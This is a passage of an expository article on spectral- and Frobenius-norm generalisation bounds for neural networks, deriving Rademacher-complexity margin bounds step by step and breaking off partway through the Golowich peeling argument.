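# Spectral-norm and Rademacher complexity bounds for neural networks: what they assume and how they transfer to new architectures and losses

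## What a generalisation bound promises, and the norms it uses

A generalisation bound is a theorem that limits how much worse a trained model can do on new data than on its training data. In one large family of these theorems for neural networks, the bound depends on the size of the weights, measured with matrix norms, rather than on the number of weights. The three best-known results in that family are *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky, 2017), *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks* (Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro, 2017) and *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks* (Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir, 2017). Researchers often want to apply these results to architectures, losses and kinds of data that the original proofs do not cover. Whether they can depends on which assumptions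 each proof uses, and at which step.

### Risk, gap and the guarantee

A loss ℓ(f(x), y) between 0 and 1 scores the prediction f(x) against the true label y. For classification, the simplest loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The theory assumes that the n training examples (x_1, y_1), …, (x_n, y_n) come independently from one unknown distribution, and that future examples come from it too. The population risk of f is its expected loss on a fresh example, R(f) = E ℓ(f(x), y). The empirical risk is its average loss on the training examples, R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(x_i), y_i). The generalisation gap is R(f) − R̂(f).

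If someone picks f before looking at the data, the gap is easy to control. The empirical risk is then an average of n independent numbers, and Hoeffding's inequality keeps the gap below √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) with probability at least 1 − δ. For n = 50,000 and δ = 0.01 that is about 0.7 percentage points. A trained network is different, because training selected it for its low loss on these very examples. Its empirical risk is therefore a biased estimate of its population risk, as Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin (2021), in *Deep learning*, a survey of the statistical theory, point out, and the law of large numbers does not apply to it directly. The usual way round this is to fix a function class F in advance, for example all networks whose weights satisfy given norm limits, and to control the gap for the whole class at once:

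With probability at least 1 − δ over the sample, every f in F satisfies R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + ε.

Here ε depends on n, δ and the class F. The probability refers to the inequality holding for every function in F at once. The inequality therefore covers whichever function in F the training algorithm returns, so the theorem needs no analysis of the optimiser. However, ε must be large enough for the worst function in F, even if no sensible training run would produce it.

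The probability in this statement is over the random draw of the training sample, so δ is not the chance of an error on the next input. The inequality limits the gap, not the risk itself, so a network that mislabels 60% of its training images and 61% of new ones still satisfies a tight generalisation bound.

An error rate cannot exceed 1, so a bound whose right-hand side is 1 or more is vacuous. It is still a correct theorem, but it carries no information. Many bounds for deep networks are vacuous. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, compare the main approaches and list norm-based bounds as computable but vacuous for deep networks. They list bounds from the older parameter-counting approach as both vacuous and not computable.

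### The network

A feedforward network with L layers alternates weight matrices with fixed nonlinear functions:

F(x) = σ_L(A_L ⋯ σ_2(A_2 σ_1(A_1 x)) ⋯ ).

Training changes the matrices A_1, …, A_L but not the nonlinearities σ_1, …, σ_L. The most common nonlinearity is the ReLU, which replaces each negative coordinate with zero. The width h is the largest dimension of any matrix, and every input has Euclidean length at most B. For classification, the output is a vector with one score per class, and the predicted label is the highest-scoring class. Some papers omit the last nonlinearity, which does not affect anything below.

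### Why counting parameters fell short

The classical measure of a class of binary classifiers is its Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. A class shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of labelling them 0 or 1, some function in the class produces exactly that labelling. The VC-dimension V is the size of the largest set that the class shatters; for straight lines in the plane it is 3. Up to logarithmic factors, the gap over the whole class is at most of order √(V/n). The 2021 survey by Bartlett and colleagues also states that the gap is this large for some distribution, so improving the rate requires a smaller class or an assumption about the data, not just a better proof.

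For ReLU networks with W weights and L layers, *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) shows that the largest possible VC-dimension V lies between constant multiples of WL log(W/L) and WL log W. A network of L layers of width h has about Lh² weights, so V is about L²h² and the guarantee is of order √(L²h²/n).

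On real networks this number is too large to be useful. For example, a network with three hidden layers of 512 units, trained on CIFAR-10, has 1,735,178 parameters and four weight matrices, so WL is about 6.9 million. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small images in ten classes, with 50,000 for training, so √(WL/n) is about 12. The theorem then limits the error rate to 1,200%, before any constants or logarithms. Reducing that figure to 100% would take about seven million training images.

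One might still hope that the theory is merely pessimistic, and that the networks training can actually reach form a much smaller class. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested this by replacing the training labels with random ones and training again, with the same architectures and the same hyperparameters. The networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly. These are their CIFAR-10 results without data augmentation or weight decay, in per cent:

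| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small version) | 1,649,402 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| AlexNet (small version) | 1,387,786 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Three hidden layers of 512 | 1,735,178 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |

On ImageNet, which has over a million images and 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network still reached 95.20% training accuracy on random labels. Training took only a small constant factor longer than it did on the true labels.

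Images with random labels are a valid data distribution, and on that distribution the class of all weight settings of the Inception network contains a function with a gap of about 0.9. Any ε that holds for this class under every distribution must therefore be at least that large, including for the true labels, where the actual gap was about 0.14. Letting ε depend on the images does not help either. Rademacher complexity measures how well a class can match random signs on the given inputs, regardless of their labels, and Zhang and colleagues expect it to be close to its maximum of 1 for such networks.

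Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, conclude that even the effective class, meaning the functions that the training algorithm can reach, is not simple. That seems right, since the same algorithm found the memorising networks. But networks that fit the true labels may have smaller weights than networks that fit random ones, so a class defined by a limit on weight size could include the former and exclude the latter. Zhang and colleagues allow for this possibility when they add that their reasoning holds unless one restricts the network further.

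Sterkenburg and colleagues also describe a limit that no restriction of this kind removes. Suppose the labels are noisy, so that even the best possible classifier errs on a fraction q of new examples. A network that fits its training set perfectly then has a gap of at least q, however large n is. They call bounds in this situation vacuous, which seems too strong when q is small. If q is 3%, a bound of 5% would be useful, although more data could not shrink it to zero.

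### From the number of weights to their size

Size-based guarantees are modelled on the one for the linear predictor x ↦ w·x. If w has length at most M, the predictor's gap is of order MB/√n for Lipschitz losses, whatever the number of coordinates of w. Bartlett (1996), in *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important …*, extended the idea to networks of sigmoid units, which squash their output into a bounded range. If the absolute weights into each unit sum to at most A, his error bound depends on A, on the depth and only logarithmically on the input dimension, so a layer may have any number of units. But the bound depends severely on depth, because it contains the factor (cA) raised to the power L(L+1)/2, for a constant c. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015), in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks*, studied ReLU networks using the p-norm of the weights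 into each unit and the q-norm of the results across units. They found that the bound does not depend on width when 1/p + 1/q is at least 1, a condition that the ordinary sum of squares, p = q = 2, just meets. They also showed that if only the overall size of the weights is limited, exponential dependence on depth is unavoidable.

### Four matrix norms

The later bounds combine several norms of each weight matrix, and these norms can differ greatly on the same matrix. All but one depend only on the singular values s_1 ≥ s_2 ≥ … ≥ 0. A matrix maps the unit sphere to an ellipsoid, and the singular values are the lengths of the ellipsoid's half-axes.

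The spectral norm ‖A‖ is the largest singular value, s_1, which is the largest factor by which A can stretch a vector. The Frobenius norm ‖A‖_F is the square root of Σ s_i², which is also the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The Schatten p-norm is the p-norm of the singular values, (Σ s_i^p)^(1/p), so p = 2 gives the Frobenius norm and p = ∞ the spectral norm. The (2,1) norm in the spectral bound of Bartlett and colleagues, written ‖Aᵀ‖₂,₁, is the sum of the Euclidean lengths of the rows of A. Each row holds the weights into one unit, so this norm depends on how the weights are distributed over the units, not only on the singular values.

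Three 1000 × 1000 matrices, all with spectral norm 1, show the range:

| Matrix | Spectral | Frobenius | (2,1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal | 1 | 31.6 | 1000 |
| Rank one, every entry 1/1000 | 1 | 1 | 31.6 |
| Rank one, all weight in one row | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An orthogonal matrix has 1,000 singular values equal to 1, so its Frobenius norm is √1000, and each of its 1,000 rows has length 1. The evenly spread rank-one matrix has a million entries of 1/1000, whose squares sum to 1, and each row has length 1/√1000. The third matrix has the same singular values as the second, and only the (2,1) norm differs between them. For any h × h matrix, ‖A‖ ≤ ‖A‖_F ≤ ‖Aᵀ‖₂,₁ ≤ √h ‖A‖_F ≤ h‖A‖.

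The differences between these norms compound with depth. For ten orthogonal layers of width 1,000, the product of the spectral norms is 1 and the product of the Frobenius norms is 10¹⁵.

Even with a favourable product of spectral norms, a norm-based bound beats parameter counting only if the weight matrices have some structure. Neyshabur and colleagues calculate that, in the best case, their 2017 bound improves on √(L²h²/n) only when ‖A‖_F is well below √(h/L) ‖A‖ in each layer. For ten layers of width 1,000, the ratio ‖A‖_F/‖A‖ must be well below 10, but it is 31.6 for an orthogonal matrix and about 16 for a matrix of independent Gaussian entries. The bound therefore offers no improvement for weights that look random. For it to help, training would have to produce matrices dominated by a few directions.

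Schatten norms with small p describe that kind of structure. Ledent, Alves and Lei (2025), in *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks*, use values of p below 1, where the expression is strictly a quasi-norm because the triangle inequality fails. Its p-th power, Σ s_i^p, tends to the rank as p goes to 0, and small singular values contribute more to the sum as p falls. For a matrix with one singular value of 1 and 999 of 0.01, the sum is about 1.1 at p = 2, 11 at p = 1 and 631 at p = 0.1, compared with a rank of 1,000.

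### The Lipschitz constant of a network

The spectral norm has a special place because it controls how far a whole network can magnify a difference between two inputs. The largest such factor is the network's Lipschitz constant. By definition of the spectral norm, ‖Ax − Ax′‖ ≤ ‖A‖ ‖x − x′‖. The ReLU never increases the distance between two numbers, so applied to each coordinate it never increases the distance between two vectors: it is 1-Lipschitz. If all the nonlinearities are, then going through the network one layer at a time gives

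‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ ‖A_L‖ ⋯ ‖A_2‖ ‖A_1‖ ‖x − x′‖.

The condition on the nonlinearities is worth checking in each new architecture. Max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each window of an image, is 1-Lipschitz when the windows do not overlap. When a coordinate can fall into as many as m windows, Bartlett and colleagues prove a constant of √m in their spectral-bound paper, so each such layer with m = 9 contributes a factor of 3. If the nonlinearities also map zero to zero, setting x′ = 0 shows that no output is longer than B times the product of the spectral norms. Bias terms can invalidate this bound on a single output, but not the bound on the difference between two outputs, where they cancel.

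The product of the spectral norms is only an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. Suppose A_1 maps a number x to the pair (x, −x), a ReLU is applied to each coordinate, and A_2 adds the results. The network computes |x|, which has Lipschitz constant 1, but each matrix has spectral norm √2, so the product is 2. Multiplying the matrices before taking the norm does not give a valid bound, because A_2A_1 = 0 and the network is not constant.

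In a ReLU network, multiplying A_1 by 10 and dividing A_2 by 10 changes neither the function nor the product of spectral norms. Multiplying only the last matrix of a classifier by 10 makes the product ten times larger without changing any predicted label, so the product alone cannot measure a classifier's complexity. The margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, also grows tenfold, which is why the spectral bounds for classifiers divide the product by a margin γ.

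## From Rademacher complexity to a high-probability risk bound

Rademacher complexity gives the ε in a guarantee that covers a whole function class. The textbook *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) traces this use to papers by Koltchinskii and Panchenko and by Bartlett and Mendelson, written between 2000 and 2002. Bartlett et al. and Golowich et al. both rely on the now-standard derivation for their network bounds, so those bounds require the same assumptions.

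### How well a class matches random signs

Take n independent signs ε_1, …, ε_n, each +1 or −1 with probability one half. The empirical Rademacher complexity of a class F on a sample S is

Rad_S(F) = E_ε sup_{f ∈ F} (1/n) Σ ε_i f(x_i).

The supremum is inside the average, so the best function can differ for each draw of the signs. The average is large if, for most draws, some function in F is positive where the signs are positive and negative where they are negative. Averaging again over samples of size n gives the expected Rademacher complexity, Rad_n(F).

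A class with a single function has complexity zero, because the random signs cancel on average. A class that can produce every pattern of +1 and −1 on the sample has complexity 1. For a finite class of N functions with values ±1, Massart's lemma bounds the complexity by √(2 ln N/n), which is about 0.05 for a million functions and 10,000 examples.

The risk bound applies this measure to losses rather than predictions. The loss class G contains the function (x, y) ↦ ℓ(f(x), y) for each f in F. The three steps below follow the chapter *Rademacher Complexity and VC-Dimension* in Mohri, Rostamizadeh and Talwalkar's machine learning textbook (2012).

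### Step one: the largest gap stays near its mean

Let Φ(S) be the largest gap in the class, the supremum of R(f) − R̂(f) over all f in F. Φ(S) is random because it depends on the sample, and McDiarmid's inequality bounds the probability that it exceeds its mean by a given amount. If a function of n independent variables changes by at most c_i when only the i-th variable changes, for each i, then it exceeds its mean by t or more with probability at most exp(−2t²/Σ c_i²).

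Replacing one training example leaves every R(f) alone and moves every R̂(f) by at most 1/n, because the loss lies between 0 and 1. The largest gap therefore moves by at most 1/n as well. With c_i = 1/n the failure probability is exp(−2nt²), and setting this equal to δ/2 gives, with probability at least 1 − δ/2,

Φ(S) ≤ E Φ(S) + √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

The second term has the same form as Hoeffding's bound for one function chosen in advance. The richness of the class affects the mean of the largest gap but not how much the gap fluctuates.

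This step relies on the examples being independent, though McDiarmid's inequality does not require them to share a distribution. It also relies on the range of the loss. A loss between 0 and c multiplies the square root by c, and an unbounded loss may have no finite c_i. Finally, the class F must be fixed before seeing the data. If F were "all networks whose norms are no larger than those of the trained network", replacing one example could change the trained network and therefore F, and Φ could then change by far more than 1/n.

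### Step two: a second sample and random signs

The mean E Φ(S) still contains the unknown risk R(f). Symmetrisation removes it by means of a second sample S′ of n examples from the same distribution. The second sample exists only in the proof, and nobody has to collect it. Write ℓ_i(f) for the loss of f on the i-th example of S, and ℓ′_i(f) for its loss on the i-th example of S′. The risk of f is its expected average loss on S′, so

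E Φ(S) = E_S sup_f E_{S′} (1/n) Σ [ℓ′_i(f) − ℓ_i(f)] ≤ E_{S,S′} sup_f (1/n) Σ [ℓ′_i(f) − ℓ_i(f)].

The inequality holds because choosing f after seeing S′ can only raise the result. Now exchange the i-th examples of S and S′. This flips the sign of the i-th term, but it cannot change the expectation, since the two examples are independent draws from one distribution. The same is true for any set of exchanges, so one can multiply each term by a random sign ε_i without changing the expectation. Splitting the supremum into one part for each sample then gives

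E Φ(S) ≤ E sup_f (1/n) Σ ε_i ℓ′_i(f) + E sup_f (1/n) Σ (−ε_i) ℓ_i(f) = 2 Rad_n(G).

The last equality holds because −ε_i has the same distribution as ε_i.

The proof needs independent and identically distributed data for the exchange step. With dependent examples, such as successive frames of a video, exchanging one pair while leaving its neighbours in place can alter the joint distribution. If the examples are independent but come from different distributions, the exchange still works as long as each example in S′ has the same distribution as its partner. The result then bounds the average risk over the training distributions, which may differ from the risk on future data. This step does not depend on the range of the loss. Course notes from the University of British Columbia state the inequality for any class of real-valued functions and any distribution.

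The maximum discrepancy of a class helps explain why random signs matter for generalisation. Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, define it as the largest difference between a function's average on the first half of the sample and its average on the second half. For functions with values between −1 and 1, in a class that contains −f whenever it contains f, they prove that the expected discrepancy and the Rademacher complexity (which they define with 2/n in place of 1/n) differ by at most 4√(2/n). Random signs split the sample into two random parts, and the complexity is high when some function in the class can behave very differently on the two. Such a function could also behave differently on training data and new data.

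### Step three: measuring the complexity on the sample

The expected complexity Rad_n(G) depends on the unknown distribution, but Rad_S(G) depends only on the sample. Replacing one example changes Rad_S(G) by at most 1/n, so McDiarmid's inequality applies a second time. With probability at least 1 − δ/2, Rad_n(G) is at most Rad_S(G) + √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)). The two applications fail together with probability at most δ. The complexity enters with a factor of 2, so the second square root counts twice, and the total is three:

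With probability at least 1 − δ, every f in F satisfies R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + 2 Rad_S(G) + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

This step makes the same assumptions as step one. It can be skipped if a bound on the complexity holds for every possible sample, because the same number then bounds Rad_n(G), and the last term falls to √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

Everything on the right-hand side is now a function of the training data, and Bartlett and Mendelson show that a single draw of the signs gives a good estimate of the complexity when n is large. Computing this estimate requires taking a supremum over the class. For classifiers with values ±1, the best correlation with a draw of signs equals 1 − 2e, where e is the lowest training error that the class can reach with those signs as labels. Finding that minimum is computationally hard for some classes. Training a network on random labels, as Zhang and colleagues did, finds one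 function that fits them well, which gives a lower bound on the complexity. A risk bound needs an upper bound that holds for every function in the class, and for networks this has to come from a proof.

The choice of loss matters too. For the zero-one loss, which simply counts errors, and for classifiers with values ±1, Mohri and colleagues show that Rad_S(G) is exactly half of Rad_S(F). The bound becomes

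error ≤ training error + Rad_S(F) + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

If a class can fit every labelling of the sample, Rad_S(F) is 1 and the bound is vacuous. Restricting the norms of a classifier's weights does not help by itself, because rescaling the last weight matrix does not change the predicted labels. Norms can enter the bound only through a loss that depends on the size of the scores.

### Removing the loss: contraction and the ramp

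Most results bound the complexity of the predictors F, not of the losses G. Talagrand's contraction lemma connects the two. Suppose that f(x) is a single real number and that, for each example, the loss is a function φ_i of that number with Lipschitz constant at most K. Then

Rad_S(G) ≤ K · Rad_S(F).

The proof replaces one φ_i at a time. Fix the signs ε_2, …, ε_n and let A(f) be the sum of the corresponding terms. Averaging the supremum over the two values of ε_1 gives half the supremum, over pairs of functions f and g, of

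A(f) + A(g) + φ_1(f(x_1)) − φ_1(g(x_1)).

The Lipschitz condition bounds the sum of the last two terms by K|f(x_1) − g(x_1)|. Exchanging f and g does not change A(f) + A(g), so removing the absolute value does not change the supremum. The resulting bound is the average over ε_1 of the supremum of A(f) + ε_1 K f(x_1), with K f(x_1) in place of φ_1(f(x_1)). Repeating this for the other examples proves the lemma. The only new assumption is that the loss is Lipschitz in a single real output.

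The zero-one loss fails this assumption, because it jumps from 1 to 0 as the score crosses the decision boundary. The ramp loss replaces the jump by a slope. For a binary label y = ±1 and a real score f(x), the margin is m = y f(x), and the ramp loss with parameter γ > 0 is

- 1 if m ≤ 0,
- 1 − m/γ if 0 < m < γ,
- 0 if m ≥ γ.

An example on the right side of the boundary with a margin of γ/4 thus has loss 0.75. The ramp loss lies between 0 and 1, as McDiarmid's inequality requires, and its Lipschitz constant is 1/γ, as contraction requires. It is also never smaller than the zero-one loss, so a limit on the expected ramp loss is a limit on the probability of error. Writing R̂_γ(f) for the average ramp loss on the training examples, the result is the margin bound:

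error ≤ R̂_γ(f) + (2/γ) Rad_S(F) + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

The empirical margin loss R̂_γ(f) is at most the fraction of training examples with margin below γ, which is easy to compute. The complexity term no longer depends on the labels, so at a given γ they affect the bound only through the margins.

The ramp loss is used to evaluate the trained model, and training need not minimise it. Most classifiers are trained on cross-entropy, which is unbounded and would fail at step one. The bound still applies to them because the theorem covers every function in F, however it was found. A guarantee about the cross-entropy itself needs another argument or a clipped loss.

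With more than two classes, the margin depends on a vector of scores, so the scalar contraction lemma no longer applies. Bartlett and colleagues prove that the margin is 2-Lipschitz in this vector, which makes the ramp loss 2/γ-Lipschitz, but the complexity of the vector-valued class must still be bounded. Bartlett and Mendelson use Gaussian complexity, which replaces the random signs with Gaussian variables. Their bound adds up the complexities of the separate outputs, so it can grow with the number of classes. The 2017 spectral bound avoids an explicit dependence on the number of classes by using covering numbers instead of contraction.

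### A linear predictor in numbers

For linear predictors one can carry out the whole calculation. Let F contain the functions x ↦ w·x with ‖w‖ at most M, and let every input have length at most B. For given signs, the best w points in the direction of Σ ε_i x_i and has length M, so

Rad_S(F) = (M/n) E‖Σ ε_i x_i‖ ≤ (M/n) √(Σ ‖x_i‖²) ≤ MB/√n.

The first inequality bounds the mean of a length by the square root of its mean square. In the expanded square, the products of different examples average to zero because ε_i ε_j has mean zero for i ≠ j, and no step uses the dimension of x.

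If M = 10, B = 1, γ = 1, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the complexity is at most 10/100 = 0.1, so the complexity term is 0.20. The confidence term is 3√(ln 40/20,000), or about 0.04. So with 95% probability, the error rate of every such predictor is at most its empirical margin loss plus 0.24. For a classifier with an average ramp loss of 3%, this guarantees an error rate of at most 27%, which is weak but not vacuous.

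The bound is much more sensitive to the norm and the margin than to δ. Lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.001 raises the confidence term only from 0.04 to 0.06, while doubling the norm or halving the margin adds 0.20 to the complexity term. To keep the complexity term constant, the number of examples must grow with the square of MB/γ. Bounds for deep networks have the same form, with a product of norms over the layers in place of M, so they need many examples when that product is large.

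The bound MB/√n holds for every sample whose inputs have length at most B, so we can skip step three here, and the total improves to 0.20 + 0.01. Keeping step three, however, lets us use the middle expression in the calculation, which depends on the actual lengths of the inputs. If their root mean square length is 0.5, even though a few have length 1, the complexity term falls to 0.10 and the total to 0.14.

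Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David also treat the case where M limits the sum of the absolute weights and B limits the largest absolute coordinate of each input. For inputs with d coordinates, the complexity is then at most MB√(2 ln(2d)/n), so the bound now depends on the dimension, but only through a logarithm. They note that the constraint on the weights is stronger than in the Euclidean case and the constraint on the inputs is weaker, so the better choice of norms depends on what one expects of the data and of good predictors. The same choice arises at each layer of a deep network.

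### Choosing the norm and the margin after training

The margin bound as stated requires M and γ to be fixed before seeing the data. In practice, the norm of the weights is known only after training, and the best γ depends on the margins that training achieved. If the empirical margin loss in the example above is 2% at γ = 1 and 10% at γ = 2, the totals are 0.02 + 0.20 = 0.22 and 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20, so γ = 2 gives the smaller one. But choosing γ by comparing these totals violates the condition that the class and the loss are fixed in advance.

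The remedy is a union bound, which says that the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities. To choose freely among 100 classes fixed in advance, we apply the risk bound to each class with failure probability δ/100. All 100 bounds then hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. In the example, the confidence term rises only from 0.04 to 0.06, because δ appears only inside a logarithm.

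Norms and margins vary continuously, so one applies the same idea to a grid. Let the norm limits be 1, 2, 4, 8, …, numbered j = 0, 1, 2, …, and the margins 1, 1/2, 1/4, …, numbered k = 0, 1, 2, …. Give the pair (j, k) the failure probability

δ / [(j + 1)(j + 2)(k + 1)(k + 2)].

These probabilities add up to δ over the whole infinite grid. After training, one rounds the norm up and the margin down to the nearest grid values and uses the bound for that pair. The guarantee is post hoc, meaning it holds for all norms and all margins up to 1 at once, so one can evaluate it on the trained weights.

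For a trained predictor of norm 10 and a margin of 1, the grid values are 16 and 1, with j = 4 and k = 0. The complexity term is 2 × 16/100 = 0.32. The failure probability for this pair is δ/60, so the confidence term is 0.06 and the total is 0.38. With a norm limit of exactly 10 chosen in advance, the total would be 0.24. Most of the increase comes from rounding 10 up to 16, and a finer grid reduces it. If successive norm limits differ by 10% instead of 100%, the norm rounds up only to 10.8, the confidence term grows to 0.07, and the total is 0.29.

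Koltchinskii and Panchenko (2002), in *Empirical margin distributions and bounding the generalization error of combined classifiers*, use such a doubling grid for the margin, with the class held fixed. The constant in front of the complexity rises from 4 to 8, and the bound gains the term √(ln log₂(2/γ)/n), which is small (about 0.014 for γ = 0.01 and n = 10,000). They also remark that any constant above 4 can replace the 8, with a small change in the logarithmic term. This is the effect of the finer grid.

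In a deep network, each layer has its own norms, so doubling grids for the spectral norms of L layers could inflate their product by a factor of up to 2^L, which is 1,024 for ten layers. Bartlett and colleagues instead space the norm limits of each layer evenly, at steps of 1/L. If each spectral norm is at least 1, rounding then raises the product by a factor of at most (1 + 1/L)^L, which is below e. They keep the doubling grid for the margin, which doubles the leading constant of their bound from 72 to 144.

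The finer grid has many more cells, which makes the confidence term larger. Inside its square root, next to ln(1/δ), the bound contains the sum over layers of 2 ln(2 + L‖A_i‖), a similar sum for the (2,1) distances from the reference matrices, and smaller terms for the margin and the inputs. For ten layers, each with spectral norm 2 and (2,1) distance 100, with n = 50,000, γ = 1, inputs of length 1 and δ = 0.05, these logarithms add up to about 225, while ln(1/δ) is 3. The confidence term rises from 0.016 to 0.14. Statements of the theorem that hide logarithms leave out this increase. The complexity term for such a network is still orders of magnitude larger, so the union bound is not what makes these bounds vacuous.

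### Definitions that do not match

Authors define Rademacher complexity in several ways, and copying a complexity from one paper into a theorem from another can produce a false bound. The definition above has a factor of 1/n and no absolute value. Bartlett and Mendelson use 2/n and take the absolute value of the sum inside the supremum. Koltchinskii and Panchenko use 1/n with the absolute value. Lecture slides from the University of Washington leave out the division by n in the definition and put it into the theorem. For the linear class with M = 10, B = 1 and n = 10,000, the upper bounds come out as follows:

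| Source | Factor before the sum | Absolute value | Complexity | Complexity term in the margin bound, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mohri and colleagues | 1/n | no | 0.1 | 0.20, after contraction |
| Koltchinskii and Panchenko | 1/n | yes | 0.1 | 0.40 |
| Bartlett and Mendelson | 2/n | yes | 0.2 | 0.40 |
| University of Washington | 1 | no | 1,000 | of order 0.1, constant not given |

Confusing the 1/n and 2/n normalizations of Rademacher complexity makes the bound either weaker than necessary or wrong, depending on the direction of the mistake. For classifiers with values ±1, for instance, Bartlett and Mendelson add half of their complexity, which is defined with 2/n, to the training error. Inserting a complexity computed with 1/n into that formula gives half of the correct term, so the resulting bound is wrong.

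The absolute value makes no difference to the complexity of a class that contains −f whenever it contains f. Networks with a linear last layer and a symmetric limit on its weights have this property, because flipping the sign of the last matrix flips the sign of the output. Loss classes usually lack it, since losses are nonnegative. The absolute value also weakens contraction. The exchange of f and g in the proof above no longer works, and Bartlett and Mendelson's version has the constant 2K instead of K and requires φ(0) = 0. Their margin bound therefore gives 0.40 for the linear example instead of 0.20. Golowich and colleagues note that the extra factor of 2 is in general unavoidable once norms surround the sum. The factor matters little in a proof that uses contraction once, but a proof that uses contraction at every layer picks it up each time.

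The confidence terms also differ. Lecture notes from UMass assume that the absolute value of the loss is at most c and give a term of 4c√(2 ln(4/δ)/n). *Impact of Positional Encoding* (He and Xing, 2026) uses the same form in a bound for transformers. With c = 1, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, this term is 0.12, about three times the 0.04 found above, partly because a loss between −1 and 1 has twice the range of a loss between 0 and 1. The spectral-bound paper of Bartlett and colleagues is internally inconsistent, since its margin lemma has ln(1/δ) in the main text but ln(2/δ) in the appendix, where the proof is. The derivation supports ln(2/δ). At these values of n and δ, the discrepancy changes the bound by less than half a percentage point, much less than an error in the factor multiplying the complexity would.

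## Peeling off layers: the Frobenius-norm bounds of Neyshabur and Golowich

A network with one output is a linear predictor applied to features that the earlier layers compute. Training changes those features, and the bound MB/√n for linear predictors holds only when they are fixed, so a bound for the network has to cover every set of features that the earlier layers can produce. Peeling bounds the complexity of an L-layer class in terms of that of an (L−1)-layer class, and repeats this until only the inputs remain. Neyshabur and colleagues used it in 2015 and obtained a bound with a factor that doubles with every layer. Golowich and colleagues reduced that factor to about √L. Both bounds also contain the product of the layers' Frobenius norms, which is the larger problem for most networks.

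### One peeling step

Take networks F(x) = A_L σ(A_{L−1} ⋯ σ(A_1 x)) with a scalar output, so that A_L is a single row, and let the class contain all weights with ‖A_i‖_F ≤ M_i. Write g(x) for the vector that A_{L−1} multiplies. For any draw of the signs, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

Σ ε_i F(x_i) = A_L Σ ε_i σ(A_{L−1} g(x_i)) ≤ M_L ‖Σ ε_i σ(A_{L−1} g(x_i))‖.

This removes the last matrix. The next one is harder to remove because it sits inside the nonlinearity. Let w_j be its rows, and u_j the same rows rescaled to length 1. The ReLU is positively homogeneous, meaning that σ(cz) = cσ(z) for every c ≥ 0, so the length of each row can move outside:

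‖Σ_i ε_i σ(A_{L−1} g(x_i))‖² = Σ_j ‖w_j‖² (Σ_i ε_i σ(u_j·g(x_i)))².

The squared row lengths add up to at most M_{L−1}², so the right-hand side is largest when a single row has all the length and points in the best direction u. This maximum does not depend on the number of rows, which is why the width does not appear in the bound. A limit on the spectral norm would not remove the width, because all h rows of an orthogonal matrix can contribute to the sum.

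What remains is M_{L−1} times the supremum of |Σ ε_i σ(u·g(x_i))|. Without the absolute value, the contraction lemma would remove σ at no cost. With it, we need one more inequality. If u can have any length up to 1, the supremum of |S| is at most the supremum of S plus the supremum of −S, and these two have the same average by the symmetry of the signs. Hence

E sup |Σ ε_i σ(u·g(x_i))| ≤ 2 E sup Σ ε_i σ(u·g(x_i)) ≤ 2 E sup Σ ε_i u·g(x_i) ≤ 2 E sup ‖Σ ε_i g(x_i)‖.

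So removing one layer and its nonlinearity costs a factor of 2M_{L−1}. The last expression has the same form as the one we started from, with a shallower network inside, and the step applies again. An L-layer network of this kind has L−1 nonlinearities. At the bottom, E‖Σ ε_i x_i‖ is at most B√n, as for linear predictors. With P = M_1 M_2 ⋯ M_L, the result is

Rad_S(F) ≤ 2^(L−1) · BP/√n.

The survey *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) states this bound for the case where all the limits M_i are equal.

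Neyshabur and colleagues could avoid the factor of 2 for anti-symmetric activations, those with σ(−z) = −σ(z), such as tanh. Replacing u by −u then flips the sign of the whole sum, so the absolute value changes nothing. The ReLU lacks this symmetry. The exception also doesn't help with Frobenius norms, at least by the argument above, because that argument requires a positively homogeneous activation, and the only anti-symmetric activations of that kind are multiples of z. It helps only with norms that do not require homogeneity, such as the row-wise norms below.

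### Peeling inside an exponential

The factor of 2 comes from a choice between two signs at each layer, so L layers give at most 2^L combinations. The factor in Massart's lemma is √(2 ln N), which is only √(2 ln 2 · L) for N = 2^L, so these combinations should increase the bound by a factor much smaller than 2^L. Golowich and colleagues obtain exactly this √(2 ln 2 · L) term by peeling inside an exponential and taking the logarithm at the end.

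For any λ > 0, Jensen's inequality gives

n Rad_S(F) = E sup Σ ε_i F(x_i) ≤ (1/λ) ln E sup exp(λ Σ ε_i F(x_i)).

The peeling step now has to work inside the exponential, and their Lemma 1 shows that it does. Let σ be 1-Lipschitz, positively homogeneous and applied to each coordinate separately, and let G be any nonnegative, convex, increasing function. Then, for any class of vector-valued functions g,

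E sup G(‖Σ ε_i σ(A g(x_i))‖) ≤ 2 E sup G(M ‖Σ ε_i g(x_i)‖),

where the supremum on the left is over g and over all matrices A with ‖A‖_F ≤ M.

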